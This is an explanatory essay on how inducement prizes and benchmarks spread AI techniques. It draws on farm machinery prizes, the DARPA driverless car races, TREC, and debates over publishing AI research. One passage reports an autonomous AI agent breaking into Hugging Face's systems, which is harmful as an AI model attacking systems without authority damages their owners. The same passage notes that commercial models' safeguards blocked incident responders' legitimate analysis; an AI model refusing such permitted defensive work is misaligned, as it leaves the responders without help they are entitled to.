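# Inducement prizes and public benchmarks as channels for spreading AI capabilities

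## What prizes and benchmarks are, and how techniques spread through them

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever meets a stated goal, unlike a Nobel Prize, which honours work already done. Governments have offered inducement prizes for centuries. Early examples in the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), the record of a workshop, include Florence's competition to design its Duomo and the British Parliament's eighteenth-century reward for an instrument that could determine a ship's longitude. Patents and research grants displaced prizes in the early twentieth century. Prizes came back in the 1990s, according to *10 Must-Reads on Prizes*, a research review by Challenge Works, an organisation that has run more than a hundred of them. Since 2010, every US federal agency has had the power to offer one.

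Artificial intelligence research relies on benchmarks, which are similar to prizes but usually offer no money. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt reduces the idea to splitting the data in two, letting people do whatever they like with one part, and ranking their systems on the other.

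### One contest, from announcement to payment

An invented example shows how the pieces fit together. A county archive owns 400,000 handwritten pages of old hospital registers and cannot afford to have them typed. In January it offers £50,000 to the team whose program transcribes such pages most accurately by 30 September, provided that the program gets fewer than 2 characters in 100 wrong. That offer is an inducement prize. (A sponsor in more of a hurry would pay the first team to get under 2 per cent and stop there.)

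The archive pays typists to transcribe 3,000 pages by hand and publishes 2,000 of them, with the transcriptions, for teams to train their programs on. The remaining 1,000 pages and the rule for counting wrong characters make up the benchmark. Whenever a team submits a program, the archive runs it on 300 of those pages and posts the score on a public ranking called the leaderboard. The other 700 pages are a private test set, which the archive keeps secret so that nobody can fit a program to them. The archive runs each team's final program on these pages once, after the deadline.

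The contest needs the second set because a team that submits two hundred slightly different programs, and keeps every change that improves its score, will slowly learn the quirks of the 300 leaderboard pages without getting any better at reading handwriting. So in September the leading team has an error rate of 1.7 per cent on the leaderboard, but its program gets 2.6 per cent of characters wrong on the private pages. The program ranked just below it gets only 1.9 per cent wrong on those pages, so that team wins. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, also decides its winners on a separate set that it uses only once. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the public and final rankings of over a hundred Kaggle competitions to see how common this kind of fitting is.

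*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts the ways test material can leak into a system's training or test run into five types. It finds that keeping the test set private prevents only the direct type.

In October the judges rerun the winning program on their own computers and check that the team followed the rules, and the archive pays in November.

A shared task is an organised evaluation in which many teams attempt the same problem on the same data and the organisers score them all the same way. A contest like the archive's is a shared task with prize money. If the archive had offered no money and only invited every interested laboratory to transcribe the same pages by the same date, it would still have run a shared task.

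### Inventing a technique and spreading it

Suppose the winners' technique was to print modern text in a hundred imitation handwriting styles, stain the images to look old, and train on them. They invented it in one room in June, but it may take years to spread, as a genealogy firm copies it and then a bank uses it to read old ledgers. A contest can lead to an invention without spreading it. If the winners take the money and keep the method to themselves, the archive has paid for an invention that no one else uses. A contest can also spread a technique it did not produce, for example if the technique had sat in an unread thesis since 2019 until the leaderboard drew attention to it.

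Most research on prizes concerns invention. In economic theory, the great advantage of a prize over a patent is that the sponsor can pay the inventor outright and then let everyone use the result. But Challenge Works reports that entrants in most modern prizes keep their intellectual property, and competing teams have good reason to hide unfinished findings from each other. Prize money alone therefore does very little to spread techniques, and how far they spread depends on the prize's rules. Even the evidence on invention is thin, since few studies have convincingly established what would have happened without the prize. Zorina Khan of Bowdoin College, the sceptic at the National Academies workshop, complained that the benefits of prizes are diffuse and may appear in markets adjacent to the one the sponsor had in mind, but such benefits are often techniques that have spread.

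Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from those who first have it to others who can then use it. Ben Cottier's essay series *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* follows the movement of artefacts, such as trained models, datasets and code, through publication, replication, theft and leaks. But having an artefact does not always mean being able to use it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights (the trained parameters) of its Kimi K3 model, but it recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run them. As Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, "downloadable" and "usable" therefore remain far apart for most people.

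Falling costs close that gap over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown model this process in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As training methods become more efficient, the biggest investor reaches a capability first, and further gains bring it within reach of a mid-sized budget. But those gains also help the biggest investor, which by then can do considerably more, so a capability can spread widely while the leader stays just as far ahead.

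The diffusion lag is the time between the first public showing of a result and its first independent reproduction or reuse. If a result of 1.9 per cent first appears on the archive's leaderboard on 12 August, and an outside group gets the same result with its own copy of the method on 3 November, the lag is 83 days. The lag does not cover everyday use, which can come much later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that medical AI systems that already match human diagnosis in research settings will take another three to five years to gain regulatory approval, be fitted into clinics and have doctors trained to use them.

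### Five channels

Published methods and code are the most obvious channel. The archive posts the winning program, and another archive is running it the next morning. The statistician David Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, thinks this sets machine learning apart. He argues that where a field shares its data and code and runs open challenges, a researcher can be rerunning another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, and good ideas spread with almost no friction. He also credits these habits, more than any single invention, with the recent progress of AI. He labels this as opinion, but the claim about speed does not depend on it.

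Data and test environments often outlast the contest that produced them. The archive's 3,000 typed pages would help anyone working on old handwriting, whoever won. CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled pictures of things such as frogs and ships, has served as a test in more than 15,000 papers, according to a count Hardt cites.

Prizes and benchmarks also have a demonstration effect. Once somebody has shown that a thing is possible, others try harder and know where to look, even if the method is unpublished. A software company that gave up on hospital registers at 5 per cent error sees 1.9 per cent on the leaderboard and puts three engineers back on the problem.

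People carry techniques too. A member of the winning team who takes a job at the genealogy firm brings knowledge that the write-up left out, including which approaches failed. Some organisers encourage this kind of exchange during a contest. Niki Kittur of Carnegie Mellon University told the National Academies workshop about a contest where the organisers invited losing entrants to advise the finalists, and over 40 per cent did so.

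Finally, rankings advertise suppliers. Teams competing for some prizes spend far more than the prize money, partly because winning gives them what Challenge Works calls a "seal of quality" with investors and customers. In AI the best-known example has been Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few large companies test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before one release. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the same site. Such advertising spreads the use of a supplier's product even when the score is inflated, and buyers may learn nothing about the technique inside it.

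A sponsor controls some of these channels more than others. It can decide whether entrants publish their code and whether the data stay online. It has much less control over engineers changing jobs, and once a score is on a public leaderboard, the sponsor cannot take back the news that the score is possible.

### Why wider spread can raise or lower risk

Many AI techniques are dual-use, meaning that they can serve protective or civilian purposes as well as harmful ones. The more people who can use such a technique, the more likely it is that one of them will use it maliciously or carelessly. The speed at which it spreads also matters. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between a capability's arrival in the most advanced systems and its general availability, when governments, hospitals and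 power companies can prepare for it. Building the best model costs more and more, but matching any fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper, and the buffer is often only a couple of years long. It may be shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute, in an estimate cited by Commey, found that as of July 2026 the leading open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone may download and run) matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months in tests during 2025. A contest that publishes its winners' methods will probably shorten the buffer further.

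Defenders also gain. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. They completed the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines. Commey, who describes the incident, notes that nobody ran a controlled comparison. The incident does show that a restriction aimed at attackers can hinder the people responding to an attack.

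Wider access also makes power less concentrated. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists as one benefit of open weights that they let people outside a small group of powerful countries and laboratories develop, evaluate and help govern AI. Toner concludes that short delays are worthwhile but permanent restriction is not, because keeping a capability scarce as it gets cheaper would require ever more intrusive controls. Bernardi and colleagues, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), likewise want more effort to prepare society for capabilities that will spread anyway.

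### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-2 prompted the most careful attempt to weigh these effects for AI research. OpenAI announced the model, which wrote plausible English, in February 2019, but withheld the trained weights of its larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied that attackers would build their own models, that defenders needed something to study, and that secrecy protected nobody. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) observed that both sides had borrowed their ideas from computer security, and asked whether those ideas held for AI.

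Offence-defence balance is a term from the study of war for how easy attacking is compared with defending. Shevlane and Dafoe apply it to knowledge. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. The zone shifts with what the researcher releases. A bare insight helps groups already close to the frontier, working code helps weaker ones, and trained weights help those who cannot pay for the training.

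The same two conditions apply to defenders, along with three others: how many people will work on a remedy once they know of the problem, whether a remedy exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it. All three favor defenders when the problem is a software flaw. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch closes the hole completely, and computers install it automatically. By contrast, when a researcher published a way in 2003 to work out a building's master key from any single ordinary key, the only full remedy was to give up master keys.

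Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that AI misuse is more often like the keys. For example, criminals had recently used synthetic speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which can't be patched. Software that detects fake voices would help only partly, because attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it might mean monitoring ordinary calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of open science, so a paper could be harmful by their measure and still be well worth publishing.

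Shevlane and Dafoe's argument depends on what an attack targets, so it can support openness as well as restriction. The US government's AI Cyber Challenge is about finding and repairing flaws in software, which people can patch. By their reasoning, the case for openness is stronger for techniques that do this than for synthetic voices.

Later writers have mostly kept the framework and argued about its conclusion. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), extended the conclusion to the release of very capable models and again called it "tentative", because so much depends on the model and its use. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the thing to measure is marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or a web search. They argued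 that the evidence of added harm was weak for several kinds of misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe had already put what attackers would know anyway first on their list, so Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues were asking for measurements more than rejecting the framework.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) examines 1,162 studies cited in 16 reviews of AI security and finds 1.24 papers on attacking AI systems for every one on defending them. The imbalance is modest, and it does not show which side gains more, because a published attack can also prompt work on defenses.

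Commey models the question about attackers algebraically. Suppose that without publication a group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt), so publication today raises the group's expected capability at that date by *q*·e^(−λt), where *q* is how useful the capability is to the group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. At those rates, publication adds 39 per cent of *q* for the attackers after one year and 50 per cent for the defenders, who would have been slower to find a substitute. For casual wrongdoers, who would hardly look for one, λ is close to zero and publication adds nearly all of *q*. The result reverses if attackers are slower than defenders. At rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, attackers gain 3.7 times as much. Commey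 acknowledges that nobody has measured the real rates, so the verdict of 2020 remains a reasonable presumption without measurements to confirm it.

### Contest rules and four questions

A sponsor can influence how techniques spread by setting release conditions, which are contest rules on what entrants must publish, may keep private or must withhold, such as code, trained models or data. For example, the archive might pay the prize only once the winning program is online for anyone to use.

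Staged disclosure means releasing a result in steps, or to limited groups first, so that its effects can be checked before wider release. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, releasing the largest weights 264 days after the announcement. It took the idea from computer security, where the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker before telling the public. A head start helps only if defenders can use it. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average to put protection in place, and attackers need three months to find a substitute. A private head start of one year then gives defenders an 11 per cent chance of being ready first, and a longer one barely helps.

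A safety criterion makes eligibility, scoring or payment depend on limiting harm. For example, the hospital registers name patients, some of whom may still be alive, so the archive could disqualify any program that fails to blank out names from the past hundred years.

Contests differ so much in subject and period that comparing them takes a fixed set of questions. Four will do for anything from nineteenth-century farm machinery to ARC Prize, a current contest in reasoning puzzles for AI:

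1. What did the contest release, and when?
2. Who reused it, and how soon?
3. What would probably have happened without the contest?
4. Did its rules on release or safety change the risk?

The third question is the hardest to answer. Part of it is whether a rival would soon publish anyway, and Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers deciding whether to publish to set that part aside. If every researcher assumes a rival will publish next month, everyone publishes, so they recommend asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. That is sound advice for a sponsor drafting rules, but a historian of the same contest still has to ask about the rival, because a rule that held back a method for a year changed little if another laboratory posted it in the second month.

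## Farm machinery prizes and the driverless car races

The best evidence that an inducement prize can cause invention comes from prizes for Victorian ploughs, reapers and threshing machines. The Royal Agricultural Society of England awarded prizes for new machinery at its annual show, which moved to a different part of the country each year. It announced a year ahead which kinds of machine it wanted and what the prizes would be. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) matches the Society's records from 1839 to 1939, which cover 15,032 competing inventions and 1,986 awards, to more than 900,000 British patents.

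The judges tried the machines under working conditions. They ran reapers through the summer harvest on local farms, and measured how hard a team had to pull each plough, using an instrument that the Society's engineer had invented for the trials. Afterwards they let the public in and published a detailed report in the Society's journal. The shows drew almost 9 million visitors between 1853 and 1939. Inventors could also inspect larger manufacturers' machines, and the Society hoped they would borrow ideas or agree licences. Entrants could patent what they showed, which limited who could copy a winning machine.

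Some prizes helped to bring in a technique from abroad. American reapers were far better than English ones, and in 1876 the Society's representative at an exhibition in Philadelphia saw that Cyrus McCormick's machines could now bind the cut corn automatically. The Society offered a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine at its Liverpool show in 1877. No entry, including McCormick's, worked well enough, so the judges withheld the medal and kept the competition open. An improved McCormick machine won it at Bristol the next year. The Society's prize did not lead to the binder's invention, but withholding the medal in 1877 may have helped to improve the machine.

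### Separating cause from fashion

Sponsors tend to offer prizes in fields where inventors are already busy, so if patents for reapers rise in the year of a reaper prize, the prize may not be the cause. The Society happened to avoid this problem between 1856 and 1872. It had more entrants than it could test, so it put its categories on a fixed three-year rotation: tillage and drainage, then growing and harvesting crops, then preparing crops for market and food for cattle. Booms in invention are unlikely to have followed the same cycle by chance.

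Brunt and colleagues sorted the patents into categories and modelled the expected number in category *j* in year *t* as:

exp(γ₁ × log of prize money + γ₂ × number of medals + *c*ⱼ + *τ*ₜ + trendⱼ)

Here *c*ⱼ allows for some categories always producing more patents than others, *τ*ₜ for good and bad years across all categories, and the trend for each category's own rise or decline. The model then tests whether a category produced more patents than its own norm when the Society had announced prizes for it. In the rotation years the coefficient on medals is 0.077, so one more medal multiplies expected patents by e^0.077, an increase of 8 per cent. A gold medal adds 12 to 16 per cent, and doubling the prize money adds less than 1 per cent.

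Many patents are worthless, so Brunt and colleagues also counted only those whose owners paid £50 to keep them in force beyond the third year. By that measure, an extra medal increases the number of patents by 18 per cent and a gold medal by 23 per cent, but neither estimate remains statistically significant when the model also includes prize money.

Brunt and colleagues find no detectable effect of money or medals on patents over two longer periods, the whole century and 1853 to 1880. This is awkward, because if the Society had been chasing fashionable fields, the estimates without rotation should have been too high. Brunt and colleagues suggest that rotation gave inventors more warning, and that prizes may have mattered less later on, when news travelled better by other routes. Both explanations are plausible, but the causal finding rests on 17 years and 159 combinations of category and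 year. The estimates for gold medals rest on very few cases, since the Society announced only 16 gold medals in all the years studied.

There is no sign that the prizes just drew inventors away from other machines. Of the 705 people who entered during the rotation years, 454 entered at least twice, and 95 of those changed category. A prize announcement had no detectable effect on the odds that they would switch.

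The timing of patents is a harder problem, because a law of 1851 let inventors exhibit a machine before patenting it if they applied within six months of the show. A show could therefore shift applications into its own year without leading to any new machines. Inventors may also have held back finished work until their category came up. The best evidence against both concerns comes from people who patented farm machinery but never entered the contests. A gold medal raised their renewed patents by 36 per cent, and they had no exhibition deadline to meet. Brunt and colleagues think inventors in general learned from the prize schedule where improvements would be profitable. If so, the announcement alone changed what people worked on, before there was a winning machine to copy.

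Nobody has measured the copying of prize-winning machines. Patents record new inventions but not a blacksmith's imitation of a prize plough, so we don't know how long the winning machines took to spread. The manufacturer J. A. Ransome said in 1856 that the prizes had let makers in every district profit from the best examples. Other manufacturers objected to the prizes as "an undue stimulus to competition", which suggests that their rivals were catching up.

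### Medals, money and publicity

The Society's typical money prize covered about a third of the price of one winning machine, and in 1848 the makers agreed unanimously that even a win did not repay their expenses and lost time. Winners gained the Society's "mark of approval", which they could advertise. Doubling the number of money prizes in a category raised entries by 23 per cent, but larger prizes were associated with slightly fewer entries when the number of prizes was held constant.

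That comparison is better evidence for the effect of prestige than the headline finding that medals had a larger effect than money. Adding a medal and doubling the prize money are changes of different sizes, and the Society often offered a gold medal and cash in the same category, which makes their effects hard to separate. Across the century, a gold medal was associated with 53 per cent more entries, but in the basic model this figure shrinks and is no longer statistically significant once prize money is included.

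Publicity for prize winners may also have influenced other inventors. Moser and Nicholas (2013), in *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, tested this with the Great Exhibition of 1851, which brought 6 million visitors to the Crystal Palace in London. Its prizes rewarded finished exhibits, so they were not inducement prizes. After 1851, US patenting rose by 40 per cent for the prize-winning technologies compared with the other exhibits, and the result held when Moser and Nicholas allowed for earlier trends and the quality of the patents. They then compared the winners with technologies described on the front page of *Scientific American*, and concluded that publicity for promising fields may be an important part of the effect. Juries and editors may instead have chosen fields that were already about to take off, and allowing for earlier trends does not fully exclude that. The study is still the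 most direct test of whether attention leads to further invention, and it provides qualified evidence that it does.

Zorina Khan's research is less favourable to prizes. The Royal Society of Arts offered prizes for inventions from the 1750s, but according to Khan's *Prestige and Profit* (2017), it eventually recognised that they had done little for technological progress. The Society blamed its own hostility to patents and began lobbying for a stronger patent system instead. In a study of nineteenth-century industrial fairs in Massachusetts, Khan concluded that prizes helped exhibitors to advertise and sell their products more than they encouraged invention. The two societies' results may have differed partly because the agricultural society let entrants keep their patents, which a medal made more valuable.

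### A very small body of evidence

In 2012 Heidi Williams explained in *Innovation inducement prizes* why a list of successful prizes proves little. Sponsors had paid out all but a handful of the roughly 200 prizes on one such list, but this shows only that somebody met each goal. Several firms were already working on faster gene sequencing before the X Prize Foundation offered $10 million for it. Williams suggested that many prizes may mainly speed up inventions that were coming anyway. To find out, researchers need a comparison group, such as similar technologies with no prize.

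*The impact of innovation inducement prizes* (Gök, 2013) called the evidence on inducement prizes scarce. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022) found only one study that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation, the farm machinery study. It found stronger evidence for prizes that honour past work, including a 2021 study by Jin, Ma and Uzzi in which prize-winning research topics later attracted more papers and more newcomers. In July 2026, Challenge Works still found the evidence on inducement prizes thin.

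Experiments avoid the problem of comparison, but on a small scale. Williams describes one in which more than 500 programmers spent ten days on a problem from NASA, and only some of them, chosen at random, could win $1,000. The chance to win cash nearly doubled problem-solving performance. Money can therefore matter, at least for people who have already agreed to take part. Such an experiment cannot show whether a prize creates an industry, as admirers of the driverless car races say those races did.

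### Three races in four years

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, wanted vehicles that could replace soldiers on dangerous missions. It offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest across the Mojave Desert. On 13 March 2004, 15 vehicles set off from near Barstow, California, on a 142-mile course to Primm, Nevada (DARPA, 2014). None finished, and the best got 7.5 miles before getting stuck on a rock, according to R&D World.

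DARPA doubled the prize and ran the race again on 8 October 2005, over 132 miles. Twenty-three teams took part, and five vehicles completed the course. Stanford University's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen led by Sebastian Thrun, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, and Carnegie Mellon University's vehicles came second and third.

The Urban Challenge of November 2007 moved the races from desert to streets. Over about 60 miles, the cars had to merge, overtake, park and handle junctions in traffic, for a first prize of $2 million. Carnegie Mellon's Boss finished first in just over four hours. Stanford's Junior crossed the line 19 minutes later, and DARPA counted six finishers. DARPA has since used contests in other fields, including software security.

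### From the teams to the companies

The races spread techniques mainly through people. In 2009 Google recruited Thrun and Chris Urmson, a leader of the Boss team, to start a secret driverless car project. The first people it hired were all veterans of the Urban Challenge, according to New Equipment Digest. Google was therefore reusing methods from the last race less than two years after it ended. A race car's software suited one car and one set of rules, but the engineers also knew which sensors failed in dust and which approaches other teams had abandoned. By hiring from several teams, Google could combine what each had learned.

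The same people later started rivals to Google. Urmson went on to head Aurora, which develops driverless trucks. Shift Magazine's *Self-Driving DNA* (2019) also traces Argo AI, May Mobility and Cruise to the races. Cruise's connection is Kyle Vogt, who was on a student team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2004. Torc, which competed in 2007, now works on long-distance lorries with Daimler. Torc's *14 Years After the DARPA Urban Challenge* says the races taught the company to start with the simplest version of a problem.

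Sensors spread through sales. David Hall, the founder of Velodyne, entered the desert races and developed a spinning laser scanner that measures distances in every direction. He then sold it to other teams, and five of the six cars that finished in 2007 carried one. An entrant who becomes a supplier has a strong reason to spread his technique, because his rivals are also his customers.

Google's project became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers in cars with no human driver. Argo, however, closed in 2022, Velodyne merged with a competitor in 2023, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

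DARPA's rules did little to change the risks of spreading driverless technology. Every vehicle had to carry a remote emergency stop, which protected people at the races but did not affect who used the technology later. Driverless vehicles have both military and civilian uses, and although DARPA chose the goal for its military value, the best-known products so far are taxis.

### Was the technology already ripe?

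DARPA credits the races with creating the research community behind the industry, and Torc agrees, but both stand to benefit from that account. Much of the research was done before DARPA announced the first race, as Redwood City Pulse (2024), a local news outlet in Silicon Valley, points out. The US Army had sponsored three demonstration projects on unmanned vehicles in rough terrain. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon minivan steered itself for about 98 per cent of a drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego, with researchers working the pedals.

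The 2005 results also suggest that the technology was ripe. Five vehicles from several teams completed the same course, so no single team's idea can have been indispensable. Nineteen months earlier, though, vehicles using the same technology had covered no more than 7.5 miles. The parts were available in 2004, but teams lacked practice at making them work together for hours without help. A fixed date, a public failure and a second chance gave them a reason to get that practice. A steady programme of research grants might have done the same, more slowly.

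Prize money can explain only the start of the driverless car industry. Indy Autonomous Challenge's *The Autonomous Vehicle Market* cites an estimate of nearly $40 billion invested in the industry, and dates the commercial market to several years after the races, when investors began to expect profits from taxis and freight. Google's project also needed Larry Page, the company's co-founder, to pay for it after the 2008 financial crash. The races gave Page a public record of who could build such a car, and a group of engineers who had just done it.

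The races most likely brought the driverless car industry forward, as Williams expects many prizes to do, probably by years rather than decades. Nobody has tested this with a comparison like the one the agricultural society's rotation made possible, and it is hard to see how anyone could with only one driverless car industry to study.

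## Government tests of speech recognition, text search and face recognition

DARPA was testing AI systems in public long before its desert races. In 1986 Charles Wayne, one of its programme managers, built a speech recognition programme around regular shared tasks, which researchers call the common task method. A good score brought more funding rather than a prize, and the teams explained their methods to one another. NIST, the US government's standards institute, scored the systems and later ran tests of text search and face recognition. In face recognition it published the scores but not the methods, which makes that field a useful comparison with speech recognition.

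### Testing speech on shared recordings

Wayne had to overcome distrust of AI laboratories, which had received millions of dollars from DARPA in the 1960s with few conditions and delivered far less than they had promised. John Pierce of Bell Labs wrote that such researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", as Orr and Kang (2024) recount in *AI as a Sport*, a history of benchmarking. DARPA stopped funding speech research in the 1970s and did not resume for about ten years.

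Results from different laboratories were hard to compare. In the early 1960s two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people and put them on punched cards. They then tested a method on these characters, and it scored 19.6 per cent, although its inventors had reported 78.4 per cent. Both scores may have been reported honestly, since they came from different handwriting, but a sponsor who saw only the higher one would have been badly misled.

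In Wayne's programme, DARPA defined a task in detail and set a numerical target. NIST prepared recordings with correct transcripts, gave some to the teams to build their systems on, and held others back. Twice a year the teams ran their systems on new recordings, NIST scored the output, and everyone met to compare results and methods.

The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly adds, divided by the number of words spoken. TIMIT, a set of recordings that the programme paid for, includes the sentence "Don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that." A system that writes "Don't ask me to carry a oily rag that" has one wrong word and one missing word out of ten, an error rate of 20 per cent. An official can follow this rate from year to year without knowing anything about acoustics.

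Few people liked the government tests at first. Sceptics in government agencies objected that "You can not turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure", and researchers compared the tests to being back in first grade. But the researcher Kenneth Church, quoted in the textbook chapter *Datasets*, recalled that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

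TIMIT, a shared set of speech recordings, came out as a prototype on CD-ROM in December 1988. It held about five hours of speech, ten sentences from each of 630 people, and the improved version of 1990 was already divided into training and test sets. A laboratory with the disc and the scoring rule could change one component of its system, rerun the test and know the same day whether the change had helped. Church called this hill climbing, because a researcher can make progress by keeping each small change that raises the score. Shared data also made other people's ideas easier to adopt, since a team that heard about a promising technique at a meeting could try it on the same recordings and compare the scores directly. Some laboratories took part without any DARPA money, according to Orr and Kang, so they must have found the data and the comparisons valuable in themselves.

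Many researchers, including Wayne himself, credit his programme with starting a revolution in speech recognition. He and Mark Liberman described the method in a 2020 article. The summary in Interactive AI Magazine also mentions strong funding over several years, larger collections of language data and much faster computers. Any of these might have produced much of the progress, and nobody ran a similar programme without the tests for comparison.

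According to Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, only research programmes built around government tests could have won funding in America at the time. Without the tests, American speech research would probably have stayed small for longer. The tests also spread the habit of evaluation. Few papers on language processing included an evaluation in the early 1990s, but nearly all did a decade later. Church and Hestness fear that the habit has gone too far and that evaluation can turn into "mindless metrics", with papers judged on little but their numbers. Readers then learn that a method scored well but not why, which makes it harder to use the idea on another problem.

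### Text search and TREC

Wayne also helped start the next set of tests, on text search. In 1990 or 1991 he asked Donna Harman, a researcher at NIST, to build a large collection of documents for another DARPA programme. Harman suggested releasing it publicly and holding a workshop where researchers could compare their search techniques. Twenty-five organisations took part in the first Text REtrieval Conference, or TREC, in 1992. Its collection held about 750,000 documents. The largest one in common use before that had about 12,000, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), a study NIST commissioned from the research institute RTI.

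A TREC test collection consists of documents, queries, and human judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. Each team runs the queries through its own search system, and NIST scores the results. Participants can read all the papers at the conference, and everyone else gets them about six months later.

Participants also talked about what had gone wrong, which is rare even among academics. A search company representative told Rowe and colleagues that the workshops and papers had helped him avoid several lines of research that others had already found unpromising.

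The best-documented case of reuse involves Inktomi, an early web search engine. Around 1994 Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked the economist Hal Varian who knew about text search. Varian sent him to Ray Larson, who pointed him to a formula that their retired colleague William Cooper had published at TREC. Brewer built Inktomi on the formula, putting it to commercial use within a few years of the first TREC conference. Although the formula was public, he learned of it from colleagues at his own university.

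TREC also spread its data and testing methods. Of the 93 American researchers who answered RTI's survey, 91 had used the test collections, and 44 had used them for tasks that TREC never covered. Thirteen had cited TREC papers in patent filings. Among the academics, 84 per cent thought that taking part in TREC had improved their students' job prospects.

In a speech titled *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 25th Anniversary Symposium*, a NIST official said that most commercial search engines now used technology first shown at TREC, but named no engine or technique in support. Three participants, Buckley, Singhal and Mitra, had firmer evidence of progress. They ran each year's systems on the original 1992 collection and found that most had improved significantly by 1997. Their own system's results improved by 20 to 25 per cent a year. Because the collection stayed the same, easier questions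 cannot explain the improvement, but the tests do not show how fast search would have improved without TREC.

### Putting a price on TREC

Rowe and colleagues at RTI tried to estimate what TREC was worth compared with a world without it. They first considered asking researchers how much they would have spent if TREC had not existed, but most could not say, and some companies replied that they would have chosen different research. The team therefore used contingent valuation, a survey method that economists developed to price things nobody sells, such as clean air.

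The survey worked as a bidding game. It asked each respondent whether TREC had contributed at least a certain sum to the organisation's research. If the answer was yes, it offered a higher sum, and if no, a lower one, until the answer changed. RTI calculated the sums as:

(M + N × R × V × P) × X

Here M is the yearly membership fee for a data library, which RTI put at $200,000 for companies and $20,000 for universities. N is the number of search researchers in the organisation, R is the share of them whose work the respondent knew, and V is the yearly cost of one researcher, about $146,000. X is the number of years the researchers had used TREC. P is the fraction of their cost that the respondent considers, and it starts at 50 per cent. For a company where the respondent knew the work of all ten researchers and they had used TREC for five years, the first offer would be about $4.7 million.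 It would rise to $6.1 million after a yes and fall to $2.8 million after a no.

The answers added up to $105 million in benefits between 1992 and 2009, or $153 million after RTI scaled them up to cover organisations that had not replied. TREC cost about $29 million to run, and participants spent about $1 million more to attend. The study also gives a running cost of $41.7 million, but its yearly figures add up to $29 million, the same amount of public support that Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) report. After discounting later benefits and costs at 7 per cent a year, Rowe and colleagues calculated that every dollar spent on TREC brought researchers $3.35 in benefits, or $5.07 with the scaled-up figure.

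Those numbers are less exact than they look. RTI recruited respondents partly through TREC's own mailing list and acknowledged that many probably took part because they had benefited. The opening offer can also influence the final answer, a known weakness of bidding games. Companies accounted for $90 million of the $105 million total, but only 28 of the American respondents worked for companies. The companies' reported benefits jumped from $3.3 million in 1997 to $8.6 million in 1998, which suggests that one or two firms account for much of the total.

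Rowe and colleagues also assumed that nobody would have started anything like TREC before 2010, though their own interviews suggested that another government agency might eventually have done so. The assumption matters because two-thirds of the reported benefits came in 2000 or later, when a substitute might have existed. NIST also chose which of its programmes to study, picking ones that seemed to have affected industry. The 16 such studies it carried out between 2000 and 2011 had an average ratio of 47 to 1, well above TREC's.

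Even so, on RTI's assumptions, TREC would have lost money only if respondents had overstated the benefits more than threefold. It probably paid for itself, but the $3.35 figure is unreliable.

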